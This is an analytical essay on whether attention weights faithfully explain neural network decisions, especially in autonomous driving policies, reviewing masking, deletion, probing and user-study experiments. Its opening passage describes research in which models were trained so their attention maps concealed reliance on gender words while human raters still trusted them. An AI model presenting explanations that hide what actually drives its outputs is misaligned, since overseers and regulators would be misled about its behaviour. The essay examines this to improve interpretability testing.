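Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can rely on words that receive almost no attention weight. In one task, models used short biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. The researchers chose the data so that gender words were informative, and a recurrent model scored 96.4 per cent with these words and 93.3 per cent without them. The words received half the attention in the original model and less than a tenth of one per cent in altered models, which still scored 96 per cent or more.

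Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the altered ones. They still rated the altered highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the original. There were only three raters, but their answers were almost unanimous. The method worked less well in a harder sentiment task, where two simpler kinds of model lost much of their accuracy.

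The result matters when a developer offers an attention map to a regulator as evidence. It doesn't mean the maps in the earlier sections are false, because nobody trained those driving policies to mislead.

### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova observe that most papers in the dispute asked which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and that the person who wants to know is usually a developer. Scoring the inputs directly takes little more effort than using attention, since a gradient requires one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also find it odd to judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of simply using the gradients.

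Their argument is persuasive for that purpose, but the alternatives also have faults. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. A gradient measures only sensitivity, so estimating how much the present input contributed takes a further step, such as multiplying the gradient by the input. Even an accurate list of scores shows little about how the inputs work together.

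Bastings and Filippova also report two doubts about the dispute. The first is that text classification may have been the wrong task, because random weights barely hurt performance on it, whereas uniform weights make translation much worse. The second, from Grimsley and colleagues, is more fundamental. They object that nobody can change attention while holding everything else constant, as a causal explanation would require. This seems too strong, because a programmer can overwrite the weights and leave the values untouched, as Jain and Wallace did. The objection does hold for a single weight, which no one can change without changing the others.

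### Later tests on transformers

Later work mostly supports the cautious reading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the criticism similarly, stating that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention weights. Developers still use the weights, which *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes as a common practical tool for debugging.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an example from number theory, where the inputs are numbered positions. Its experiments used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity and measures the effect on the output. Position 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head reported. Position 11 was one of the two positions with the most attention, but its effect was not among the ten largest. The weights did correctly suggest that prime-numbered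 positions matter. An attention map for a driving policy might likewise show correctly that other vehicles matter but highlight the wrong one.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model. This increased the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent but had no effect on performance. Adding commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions, which suggests that such tokens matter through the content of their vectors. The evidence about weights is limited because the average weight rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, and because they checked the increase for tokens five places away but tested performance at distances of 40 to 90.

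The same mismatch can occur when the weights apply to parts of a network. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied weights on the outputs of earlier stages. In one case, removing one source had five times the effect of removing another, even though its weight was less than half as large. Policies that weight encoders or sub-networks may have the same problem.

Two papers are more favourable to attention. One, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), gives each attention head its own coefficient, learned from experiments that remove random sets of tokens. On new text, the combined weights predicted each token's influence about as reliably as new removal experiments, and several times faster. They did so in cases where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. Attention weights can contain good information about influence, but removal experiments were needed to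 learn which heads to trust. For a small driving policy that runs in well under a second, removing vehicles from the input directly may be simpler.

*CVTA* (2026) reports that the attention weights in a forecasting model are faithful. The researchers masked the three variables with the most attention and, separately, the three with the least, and measured the change in prediction error. Masking the least attended variables had almost no effect, but this was close to guaranteed. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.01 and rescaling the rest moves the layer's output by only about one per cent of the distance between that output and the token's value. Comparing the attention ranking with a gradient ranking, as Serrano and Smith did, would have been a harder test.

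Removal experiments need controls too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined switching off single heads in GPT-2. It recommends checking that the code removes what it is meant to remove, using a continuous measure of the output, and comparing the effect with that of similar heads on fresh data. For Leurent and Mercat's policy, this measure would be the three reward estimates, since the chosen action could stay the same even if the estimates moved almost enough to change it.

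### The same tests on a driving policy

The results from text models do not apply equally to all driving policies. Leurent and Mercat's network resembles the word-by-word models, whose attention weights did fairly well as explanations, while a transformer with several layers is more like the recurrent models.

To build a uniform-weight baseline, an experimenter would give each of the n tokens present a weight of 1/n and retrain the policy from scratch. Overwriting the attention weights of a trained policy would be a different test, because its later layers have never received such averages. Deep Sets is close to this baseline because it adds up all vehicles equally. Contreras and colleagues found that ego-attention was clearly better than Deep Sets on the highway but not on unprotected left turns. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the highway would therefore be the better place to study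 the attention maps. A multi-task policy needs a separate baseline result for each manoeuvre, because attention could be essential for left turns but useless for right turns.

If a network performed well with uniform attention weights, that would show that the task can be done without learned attention. A policy that did learn its attention weights could still depend on them.

Comparing attention weights across seeds would mean training perhaps eight policies and giving them all the same recorded observations. The heads would have to be matched first, because the head that follows traffic from the left may be the first in one policy and the second in another. The weights probably vary more across seeds in reinforcement learning than in the text models, because each policy also gathers its own training data. This comparison is necessary for claims about a reward or a design, but not for a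 claim about one trained network, such as that its weights change with the task vector.

The test with frozen weights would train a simple network to copy the policy's actions, with the vehicles weighted as in the original policy. It should also try alternative weights, including ones based on distance. If the network copies the policy just as well with distance-based weights, the learned weights are no more useful to it than distance.

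Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test is harder to pass for sequential decisions, because a driving policy's action changes the next scene, whereas a text classifier's answer does not affect the next text. Suppose a second policy has very different attention weights but picks a different action from the original only 1.5 per cent of the time. If the differences are independent across steps, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. After the first difference, the two cars are in different places and receive different observations. Two policies can therefore choose nearly the same actions on recorded scenes and still drive differently.

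A changed decision is also a less natural measure in driving than in text classification, where the decision is the whole result. A driving policy that accelerates one step too early may correct itself a tenth of a second later, or it may already have entered the path of an oncoming car. An experimenter who alters the attention weights therefore needs to measure the immediate change in the action, with the observation held fixed, separately from the effect on the rest of the drive.

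## What happens to the driving when attended inputs are removed or replaced?

Three studies have tested attention in driving networks by hiding or replacing something and measuring the effect. The networks learned by copying human drivers or an expert program, so the findings may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The closest tests on such policies come from Atari games.

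### Masking parts of a camera image

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network on recordings of human drivers to predict steering from front-camera images. The network divides each image into a 10 by 20 grid of positions and gives each position an attention weight. It multiplies the 64 features at each position by that position's weight and passes all 12,800 numbers to later layers, whereas an ego-attention layer adds up the weighted features. The later layers can treat each position differently and amplify one with a small weight, so a position's weight is a less reliable guide to its effect on the output.

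To test an attention map, Kim and Canny scattered 500 points over it, with more points where the weight was higher, and used a clustering algorithm to group neighbouring points into blobs. They then set every pixel inside one blob to zero, ran the network again, and kept the blob on the map only if the steering prediction got worse. They call the blobs that failed this test spurious. These made up 62 per cent of the blobs on one dataset and 58 per cent on another.

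By this standard, more than half of the highlighted regions were therefore unnecessary, so raw attention maps should be read with caution. The percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how much worse the prediction had to get for a region to pass. It also reports no test with masks of the same size on regions that received little attention. About 40 per cent of the attended regions passed, which would show that attention was a useful guide if only 10 per cent of random regions passed, but not if 40 per cent did.

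The test can also reject regions that matter. It measures accuracy against the human driver, so it may miss a large change in steering if the size of the error stays the same. Suppose the human steered at 5 degrees and the network predicted 4. If masking a blob changes the prediction to 6, the error is still 1 degree. The researchers also masked only one blob at a time, so hiding the left lane marking might have no effect while the right one remained visible.

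A black patch may change the steering because it looks like a new object. The paper describes the masking as setting the blob's attention weights to zero in the introduction, but as setting its pixels to zero in the method section. Zeroing the weights would block the features at those positions and leave the image intact, whereas zeroing the pixels also alters the features at neighbouring positions, because the network computes each feature from a region of the image.

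### Driving with only one vehicle in view

In the *PlanT* test, the expert program reached 96.82 per cent of its normal driving score when it could see only the vehicle with the most attention, and 29.13 per cent when it could see only the nearest one.

*Supplementary Material for PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) defines the driving score for a route as the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a completed route with two such collisions scores 100 × 0.6² = 36, and one with three scores 21.6. If the expert completed the same share of each route in both cases, its score with the nearest vehicle would correspond to two or three extra collisions per route.

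The other vehicles stay in the simulator, so the expert can hit a car it can't see. This makes the test demanding, because choosing the wrong vehicle at one critical moment can cause a crash. The test also suits this expert, which brakes for one vehicle at a time. A planner that slows down because two cars together leave no gap might need to see both.

In the same experiment, the researchers also tested a second planner, PlanCNN, which receives the scene as an overhead image and has no attention layer. They removed one vehicle at a time and ranked the vehicles by how far PlanCNN's planned path moved. When the expert saw only the top vehicle in this ranking, it reached 82.83 per cent of its normal score.

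The two rankings come from different planners, so they do not show that attention identifies important inputs better than removal does. If PlanCNN's path depends on the wrong car, a removal test should put that car first, and the expert will then drive badly. PlanT was also trained on the expert's driving, so its attention may suit that expert especially well. A direct test of faithfulness would delete vehicles one at a time from PlanT's own input and compare the resulting order with its attention weights.

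### Replacing features under each route command

In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did alter their planner's inputs. The system plans the next four seconds of driving from three front-facing cameras. Two pretrained networks process the images, one for the meaning of the scene and one for its geometry, and a planner learns from recorded trajectories. The system divides the three images into 1,530 cells. Eight queries, one for each half-second of the plan, attend to these cells, and each query includes the route command.

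The table gives the percentage of attention on each camera. For the two turns, the front camera's percentage is 100 minus the side cameras' percentages.

| Route command | Front-left | Front | Front-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 36.9 | 39.5 | 23.6 |
| Straight | – | 59.5 | – |
| Right | 15.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 |

Attention leans towards the side of the turn, though the front camera still gets the largest share. The averages cover only three scenes per command, and the scenes differ between commands. A road that bends left might draw attention to the left camera under any command. Changing the command while keeping the images the same would separate the effect of the command from that of the scene. The experimenter would have to change the command in two places, because the network that interprets the scene also receives it in its text prompt.

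Zhang and colleagues then replaced the features of selected cells with the average features of the same camera and recomputed the planned trajectory. They compared the effect of replacing the most attended cells with that of replacing three random selections of equal size. They also replaced the cells along the recorded driver's path, about 2 per cent of the total.

| Cells replaced | Mean shift of the planned positions |
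|---|---|
| The 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| A random 5% | 0.066 m |
| The 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |
| Cells along the recorded path | 0.414 m |
| The same number of random cells | 0.043 m |

This is the most direct evidence in the three driving studies that a planner's output depends on heavily weighted inputs. Part of the pattern follows from the arithmetic of attention, since a cell with almost no weight can hardly change the output. Comparing the most attended cells with those along the recorded path is a harder test. The most attended cells had about 11 times the effect of random ones, and the cells along the path had about 10 times the effect, so choosing the road ahead of the car would have identified influential cells nearly as well as using the attention weights.

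The replacement may also change the attended cells and the random cells by different amounts. If a cell that shows a lorry is far from the camera's average and a cell that shows plain asphalt is close to it, the replacement alters the lorry cell much more. Using control cells that are as far from the average as the attended ones would remove this difference. The pretrained networks have also already mixed information from other parts of the image into each cell's features, so the experiment identifies the influential cells but only approximately the influential places on the road.

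Zhang and colleagues report the shifts as averages over all 12 scenes, so the results can't show whether attention is as good a guide for left turns as for right turns, which is the main question for a multi-task policy. The average distance also combines movement along the road with movement across it. A shift of 0.7 metres along the road may mean only a slightly different speed, but the same shift sideways can put a wheel over the edge. In several of the paper's failure cases, the car starts within 0.2 metres of the edge.

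### Claims about Atari agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that are supposed to matter to an agent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the nine claims based on attention maps came with such evidence.

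Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim in a form that an experiment could contradict: some object is salient, the agent has therefore learned to recognise something, and this produces a particular behaviour. They tested three such claims on agents trained with an actor-critic reinforcement learning method. They used a version of the games in which they could edit the state of play, such as the position of a wall, before the game drew a normal image. The agents had no attention layer, and the tests covered saliency maps computed in three other ways.

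The best-known claim is about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and researchers have inferred that the agent aims at such "tunnels" to get the ball behind the bricks. An agent that recognises tunnels should respond to one wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways and found that the gap became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, so its high salience depended on location. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, although the experiment measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

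In Amidar, a maze-chase game, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. The researchers altered the display in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or changing it at random. The agent earned different rewards and often died earlier, so it did depend on the display to some extent. But the salience of the score stayed much the same under all four changes, and its small variations had little relation to the loss of reward. The salience map was therefore right about the score being an input the agent used, but it could not be used to tell which changes to the score would harm performance.

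The remaining claim was that enemies become more salient as they get closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed some sign of this, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and salience. But when the researchers changed that enemy's distance themselves, the correlation was only −0.028. The other four enemies showed no relationship under this intervention either.

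None of the three claims held as stated. Claims about attention in driving policies could fail too, since they have the same form: a car has a high weight, so the policy has learned to recognise a threat, so it brakes. But the Atari results are weak evidence of how often such claims would fail for a policy that receives a short list of vehicles.

### Deleting, moving or replacing a vehicle

Deleting an object from a planner's input tests whether the planner responds to its presence, but the object has to be moved to test whether the planner uses its position. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner, trained on a rule-based expert, that responded to the presence of roadworks but not to which lane they were in. The planner's input is a list of objects, so the researchers could edit a roadworks site that blocked the car's lane. When they moved the site to the opposite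 lane, the planned path still swerved as if the obstacle were ahead. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in front of them, the path no longer avoided the obstacle.

Moving the site showed that the cones trigger a fixed manoeuvre almost regardless of where they are. If the researchers had only deleted the cones, they might have concluded that the planner avoids obstacles in its path. A high attention weight on the cones would have looked sensible in every version of the scene, but the experiment did not rank objects by attention, so it does not show whether the cones had a high weight.

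A deletion can also change more than the experimenter intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. The input to Liu and colleagues' intersection policy lists the five nearest vehicles, so deleting one from the simulator may bring a sixth into the list, and the policy's action could change because of that sixth vehicle. Deleting the car only from the observation avoids this but leaves an empty slot. In either case, the attention weights of the other cars change.

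Replacing the car's features inside the network keeps the number of tokens the same, but the result depends on the replacement. In the kitchen robot that Zheng and colleagues studied, replacing the opening marker's value with the one from another scene had almost no effect, while setting it to zero had a large one. An average over many tokens, as in VLG-Drive, falls between the two because it has a typical size but may not resemble any real token. The choice of replacement matters less if several give the same result.

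### Inputs unlike the training data

A policy's response to an altered scene is easiest to interpret when training included scenes of that kind. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested a situation in which a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The planned speed fell, as it should, when they moved the ego vehicle closer to the parked car, but at distances below 6 metres it jumped to 36 kilometres per hour, straight towards the other car. They explain that the parked car always pulled out earlier in training, so the planner had never received a scene with the parked car still waiting at such a short distance.

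The last few metres are poor evidence about what determined the speed in ordinary scenes, and they do not show that the planner ignores parked cars. The result still matters for safety, because a real drive might lead to the same situation.

Editing a vehicle list can easily create impossible inputs by accident. If an experimenter turns a car's heading by 90 degrees in Leurent and Mercat's list but leaves its velocity unchanged, the entry describes a car sliding sideways. An edit can also put two cars in the same place. It is safer to copy a complete entry from another recorded scene and check that it fits the road and the other traffic.

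The outcome can also depend on when the experimenter makes the change. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the ego vehicle while it waited behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic to pass. In all four scenarios, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at around 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming cars were still there. In training, the expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat the vehicle's angle as a sign that it could go. Deleting an oncoming car might thus change the plan before the ego vehicle turns but have no effect a moment later.

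### One action or the whole drive

If the policy has no random element, changing one input in a fixed recorded scene shows the immediate effect of that change alone on the action. It does not show whether the effect matters when the agent is driving.

Letting the policy drive on after the change shows how the driving is affected, but adds noise. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of their unaltered planner diverge in a closed-loop simulator, where each plan affects the next scene. Tiny numerical differences change the first plan by a few centimetres, and the loop amplifies this change. The score for a single drive, out of 100, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points. Replacing random cells caused a shift of 6.6 centimetres, so its later effects in a single drive would be hard to distinguish from this noise.

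Averages over many drives are much more stable. If run-to-run variation were the only source of noise, the number of pairs of drives needed to measure a difference to within 3 points, with 95 per cent confidence, would be

(1.96 × 12 × √2 / 3)² ≈ 123

The experimenter must also decide whether to remove a car from the world or only from the policy's input. If an oncoming car disappears from the simulator, the ego vehicle can no longer hit it, and other drivers who would have waited for it may set off sooner. If the car remains but the policy can't see it, a rise in collisions shows that the policy needed the information to drive safely. The PlanT experiment hid cars only from its expert program's input. How long the car stays hidden matters too, because the policy can often recover when it is hidden for a tenth of a second but not for three seconds.

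### A protocol for a multi-task policy

The policy of Liu and colleagues is a convenient example because it handles three manoeuvres, takes five other vehicles as input and outputs a target speed. The experimenter first records many drives for each manoeuvre and picks one moment from each drive, which keeps the observations independent. Some moments should come from the approach, some from waiting at the junction and some from the turn.

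At each moment, the experimenter ranks the other vehicles by attention weight, using a rule for combining heads that was fixed in advance. The next step is to delete each vehicle in turn from the actor's input, without letting a sixth take its place. The effect of deleting vehicle i is

Δᵢ = |v(o, g) − v(o₋ᵢ, g)|

where v is the actor's target speed, o is the observation, o₋ᵢ is the observation without vehicle i, and g is the task vector. The target speed should be the one before the safety layer, because the attention weights belong to the actor. Three effects then need comparing: that of the vehicle with the highest weight, that of the nearest vehicle, and the average over the remaining vehicles, which is the expected effect of picking one of them at random.

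In this invented example, the ego vehicle is waiting at a junction. Car A is oncoming, 30 metres away, and will go straight on. Car B is 8 metres away and about to turn left into the road on the ego vehicle's right. If the task vector does not reach the attention layer, as the published description suggests, the attention weights are the same for both of the ego vehicle's possible manoeuvres. Changes in speed are in metres per second.

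| Vehicle deleted | Weight | Change, left turn | Change, right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, highest weight | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Car B, nearest | 0.20 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| One of the other three, on average | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the left turn, the attention weights correctly identify the car that holds the ego vehicle back, while distance does not. For the right turn, the same weights point to a car that hardly matters. Averaged over both manoeuvres, the changes are 2.3 for car A and 1.05 for car B. The results have to stay separate for each manoeuvre because pooling them would favour attention and hide its failure on right turns.

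In many scenes the nearest car will also have the highest weight. These scenes can't distinguish ranking by weight from ranking by distance, so the experimenter should report how common they are and base the comparison on the rest. If the difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, 100 suitable moments give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.4 metres per second. A further comparison with the nearest car on a crossing path would test the geometric rule that might also explain the intersection maps.

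The experimenter can then repeat the procedure with cars moved instead of deleted, for example by giving car A the entry of a recorded car that was turning away. If the two versions agreed, the result would be less likely to come from an empty slot or a strange input. Swapping the task vector while keeping the traffic fixed shows whether the weights, the effects or both depend on the manoeuvre. All this takes little compute. With five deletions and three task vectors, each recorded moment needs only 18 runs of the network, including the three without a deletion.

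The last test would cover whole drives. At every step, the program would rank the vehicles by attention using the full observation, hide the top one from the actor, and let the actor choose its speed from the remaining inputs. Separate sets of drives would hide the nearest vehicle, a random vehicle, or none. Each set should run once with the safety layer and once without it, because that layer may prevent the collisions that would show the actor's dependence on the hidden car.

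None of the five studies makes this comparison. VLG-Drive comes closest, since it alters the most-attended inputs and includes a random control, but it has no nearest-vehicle control and does not report effects separately for each command. PlanT compares attention with distance but measures the expert's driving. Kim and Canny report no control regions, PlanT 2.0 does not rank objects by weight, and Atrey and colleagues tested agents that play Atari games.

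## Can attention weights show how an agent reasons?

If a policy switches from braking to accelerating when a car is deleted from its input, the policy used that car, but the experiment doesn't show what the policy computed from it. Two policies can use the same car in quite different rules, and they may behave differently only at a junction where nobody tested them.

### Three rules behind one map

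Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped at a junction. Car A is 15 metres away, approaches at 7.5 metres per second and will cross the ego vehicle's path in two seconds. Nearly all the attention weight is on car A, and the policy waits. At least three rules fit this scene:

- **Distance:** wait if any car is within 20 metres.
- **Prediction:** extend each car's path over the next three seconds, and wait if it meets the ego vehicle's path.
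- **Habit:** wait at this spot, whatever the traffic.

An agent acting out of habit could still give car A a high weight, because the network may use the car to estimate future reward without changing the agent's action.

An experimenter could tell the rules apart by changing the scene and recording what the policy does.

| Change to the scene | Distance | Prediction | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waits | Waits | Waits |
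| Car A deleted | Goes | Goes | Waits |
| Car A in the same place but turning away | Waits | Goes | Waits |
| Car A 30 metres away at 15 metres per second | Goes | Waits | Waits |
| Junction and all vehicles moved 50 metres | Waits | Waits | Goes |

Deleting car A reveals the habit but doesn't show whether the policy relies on distance or prediction. Turning the car away can distinguish the two, and so can moving it back while raising its speed so that it still arrives in two seconds. Moving the junction is the least conclusive test. If the policy goes at the moved junction, its decision depends on location, but a prediction rule learned only for the usual coordinates might fail in the same way.

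These tests show which properties of the scene the action responds to, but not how the policy gets from those properties to the action. A policy that behaves like the prediction rule in every row may contain no estimate of where car A will be. It may have learned to link certain combinations of position, speed and heading directly to waiting.

Leurent and Mercat claim more than their evidence shows when they attribute the difference in driving between the policies trained with and without priority to each policy's "internal model" of how other vehicles will react. A deep Q-network learns from the rewards that followed its actions. On the priority road, other cars gave way and accelerating was rewarded, while on the other road it more often ended in a collision. The two networks could therefore learn different estimates of the reward from accelerating without representing what the other drivers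 would do.

### The matrices behind the weights

The learned matrices that produce the weights contain information that no attention map shows. In *Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture*, Dahra (2025) retrained Leurent and Mercat's design with four heads and examined these matrices using a method Anthropic researchers developed for transformers.

The method treats an attention head as two separate computations. The query-key part determines how much weight a vehicle gets. If the encoders are linear, and leaving aside constant terms, the score of car A is

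s_A = x_egoᵀ M x_A

where x_ego and x_A are the seven input numbers for each vehicle and M is a 7 by 7 matrix, the product of the encoder, query and key matrices. Each entry of M links one feature of the ego vehicle to one feature of the other car. If the entry for the ego vehicle's y position and car A's forward velocity is 4, and those features have values of 0.5 and 0.6, the pair adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the score. That multiplies car A's weight relative to the other tokens by about 3.3.

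The output-value part determines what a vehicle contributes once it has a weight. Multiplying the encoder, value and output matrices gives a 3 by 7 matrix, with one row for each action. It shows, for example, whether a higher speed for car A would raise or lower the reward estimate for accelerating.

Such matrices could even help to show whether an agent weights cars by their current distance or by their predicted position. Suppose that, for the ego vehicle's present state, car A's score changes by 0.1 for each metre of its position x and by 0.2 for each metre per second of its velocity vₓ. The score then depends on x + 2vₓ, which is where the car will be in two seconds if it keeps its velocity. If the agent used only distance, the entries for velocity would be close to zero.

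Dahra found that the trained query-key matrices had clear patterns that the untrained ones lacked. The ego vehicle's y position interacted strongly with other cars' positions and with their velocity along the y axis. Dahra suggests the network may be computing a distance. In the output-value matrices, the ego vehicle's velocity and heading stood out, as did the other cars' presence and position.

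### Problems with the matrix analysis

Multiplying the matrices is exact only if nothing nonlinear happens between the layers. Leurent and Mercat call their encoder linear but list two layers of 64 units. Dahra's printed network summary also contains only linear layers, though such a summary can omit a nonlinear function that the code applies between them. Without such a function, two linear layers can't compute anything that one can't, so the second would be pointless.

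If there is a nonlinear step between two layers, the product of their weight matrices can be badly wrong about how the output depends on the input. Suppose x is another car's sideways position in metres, relative to the agent. One unit in the first layer outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and another outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The second layer adds the two. A car 10 metres to the left and a car 10 metres to the right both give 10, so the network has computed the sideways distance. But multiplying the matrices gives 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that the network ignores x.

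The evidence for a distance calculation is also weak if the encoder really is linear. A positive entry in M linking the two y positions adds a multiple of their product to the score. If both positions are measured from the same origin and the ego vehicle is at y = 2, the product is 4 for a car at y = 2 and 20 for a car at y = 10, so the entry raises the score more for the car farther away. To favour nearer cars, the score would also need a term that falls with the square of the other car's position, which M can't produce.

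Another problem is that Dahra computed one matrix for all four heads for simplicity, although each head applies softmax to its own scores. If one head has an entry of +3 for cars on the left and another has −3, the merged entry is 0 and the specialisation disappears. This is a realistic risk because Leurent and Mercat reported that their two heads had divided the traffic by direction. The merged output-value matrix describes a car's effect correctly only when all four heads give that car the same weight.

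Dahra also used integrated gradients, averaged over 30 episodes, to measure how much each input feature contributed to the network's output. For feature j the method computes

attributionⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average gradient between x′ and x

where x is the real input and x′ a neutral one. This calculation runs through the whole network, so nonlinear layers and separate heads don't invalidate it. In the trained network, the important features were presence, position and heading. Velocity was not among them, which sits awkwardly with Dahra's suggestion that the agent slows down when relative velocity indicates a risk of collision.

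The result for presence is also hard to interpret. Presence only marks whether a line of the list contains a vehicle, so a car 5 metres away and a car 60 metres away both have a value of 1. If the neutral input was all zeros, presence rises from 0 to 1 for every car and can get a large attribution without ever changing during a drive. Dahra explains when the agent accelerates by proposing that low presence signals "clear space ahead", but these points make that doubtful.

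The agent was only moderately reliable. Dahra describes the ten evaluation episodes as successful, but two of them ended with a score of −1.0. Under the stated reward, only a collision can make a score negative, so the agent crashed at least twice. Two crashes in ten episodes are compatible with a true crash rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. The analysis covers only one trained network, and another training run might produce different matrices.

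Dahra concludes that the embedding, attention and output layers learned sensory, processing and motor functions. The architecture already imposes this division, since only the embedding layers receive the raw features and only the output layers produce the reward estimates. The more specific interpretations are more interesting, but Dahra marks several as unverified, including the idea that attention to a car's presence and velocity increases as it approaches. Dahra proposes moving the intersection to test whether the agent has generalised or memorised.

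### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) offers much stronger evidence about internal computation, but in a different kind of agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Looking ahead is useful because one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Like Leurent and Mercat's driving policy, the agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model for simulating the results of its actions. Unlike that policy, it has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

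Bush and colleagues first defined planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does. This definition gave them something to test at each stage.

The researchers began with two concepts for each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The value depends on what the agent does later, so they could fill it in only after the episode had ended.

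They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's internal activity. For each possible value k, a probe computes

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the activity at one square and wₖ is a learned vector, and it picks the value with the highest result. With 32 numbers per square and five values, a probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, which leaves it little room to work out a plan by itself. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw puzzle instead of the agent's activity. The probes on the agent's activity did far better, so the agent had computed something about its future moves that a linear probe could not get from the picture of the board.

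The decoded values usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In one example, the agent's internal plan first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. In other examples, paths grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target. These examples were selected, so they show that such revisions occur but not how often.

A probe can also find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the plan representations inside the network. They report that this changed the agent's behaviour and could steer it towards a different plan. They also found that the plans emerged in training along with the ability to perform better with extra time to compute. An attention map provides neither kind of evidence.

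The evidence comes from one agent in a small grid world with no chance events or other drivers. The layout of the agent's network matches the grid, so it was natural to look for a separate representation at each square. A driving policy that receives a list of vehicles has no such layout, so experimenters would have to look for different concepts.

### The same method at an intersection

For Leurent and Mercat's policy, a suitable concept would be whether car A will be inside the junction in two seconds. A researcher could record many drives, label each moment by whether car A was inside the junction two seconds later, and train a linear probe on the 64 numbers that enter the decoder. A probe trained on the raw list of vehicles would be the baseline.

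The baseline is especially important here because a car's position after two seconds at constant velocity is a simple sum of two inputs, so a probe could predict it in easy scenes even if the policy doesn't compute it. The most informative scenes would be those in which the simulated cars brake for a predicted collision, because assuming constant velocity then gives the wrong position.

Suppose the probe has a vector w_in for "in the junction" and w_clear for "clear of it". The experimenter could leave the traffic unchanged and alter the decoder's input z:

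z′ = z + α(w_clear − w_in)

where α sets the size of the change. If the policy then accelerates, and equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, its decision depends on that internal prediction. Car A hasn't moved, so a rule that uses only its distance can't explain the result. A policy that represents the prediction but doesn't use it would continue to wait.

Success would support the claim that the policy predicts where car A will be. It would not show that the policy compares several manoeuvres before choosing one, which is part of what Bush and colleagues mean by planning.

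### Do maps help people judge a model?

An attention map that shows little about a model's computation could still be useful if it helped people predict when the model will fail. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this using an image classifier that identified bird species and 180 people who had no background in computer vision.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to nine groups. Five groups saw the model's predictions and a map of important image regions, made by a different method for each group. Three other groups saw other kinds of explanation, such as which concepts had influenced a prediction (a method called TCAV) or how the image would have to change for the model to make a different prediction (counterfactual explanations). The last group saw only the predictions.

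Akula and Zhu measured trust by how well people anticipated the model's results. Justified positive trust is the percentage of the model's correct predictions that a person expects to be correct. Justified negative trust is the percentage of the model's errors that the person expects to be errors. Reliance rises with the sum of the two. This is a sensible measure for safety because confidence in a model that is about to fail does not raise the score.

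Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the map groups and the group without explanations, but were significantly higher with TCAV and counterfactual explanations. On a scale from 0 to 9, average usefulness ratings were between 1.5 and 2.1 for the maps and between 6.1 and 7.4 for the other explanations. The maps also didn't help people tell more reliable networks from less reliable ones when all the networks gave the same correct answer.

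The study's title is stronger than its evidence supports. All five kinds of map came from methods such as Grad-CAM, which also work on networks without an attention layer, and none showed attention weights. If the groups were equal in size, each had 20 people, and a comparison between two such groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed smaller benefits, and the main text gives no trust or reliance scores from which to judge their size. Most people also find birds harder to identify than traffic, and someone who can't tell two species of sparrow apart may learn little from a highlighted wing.

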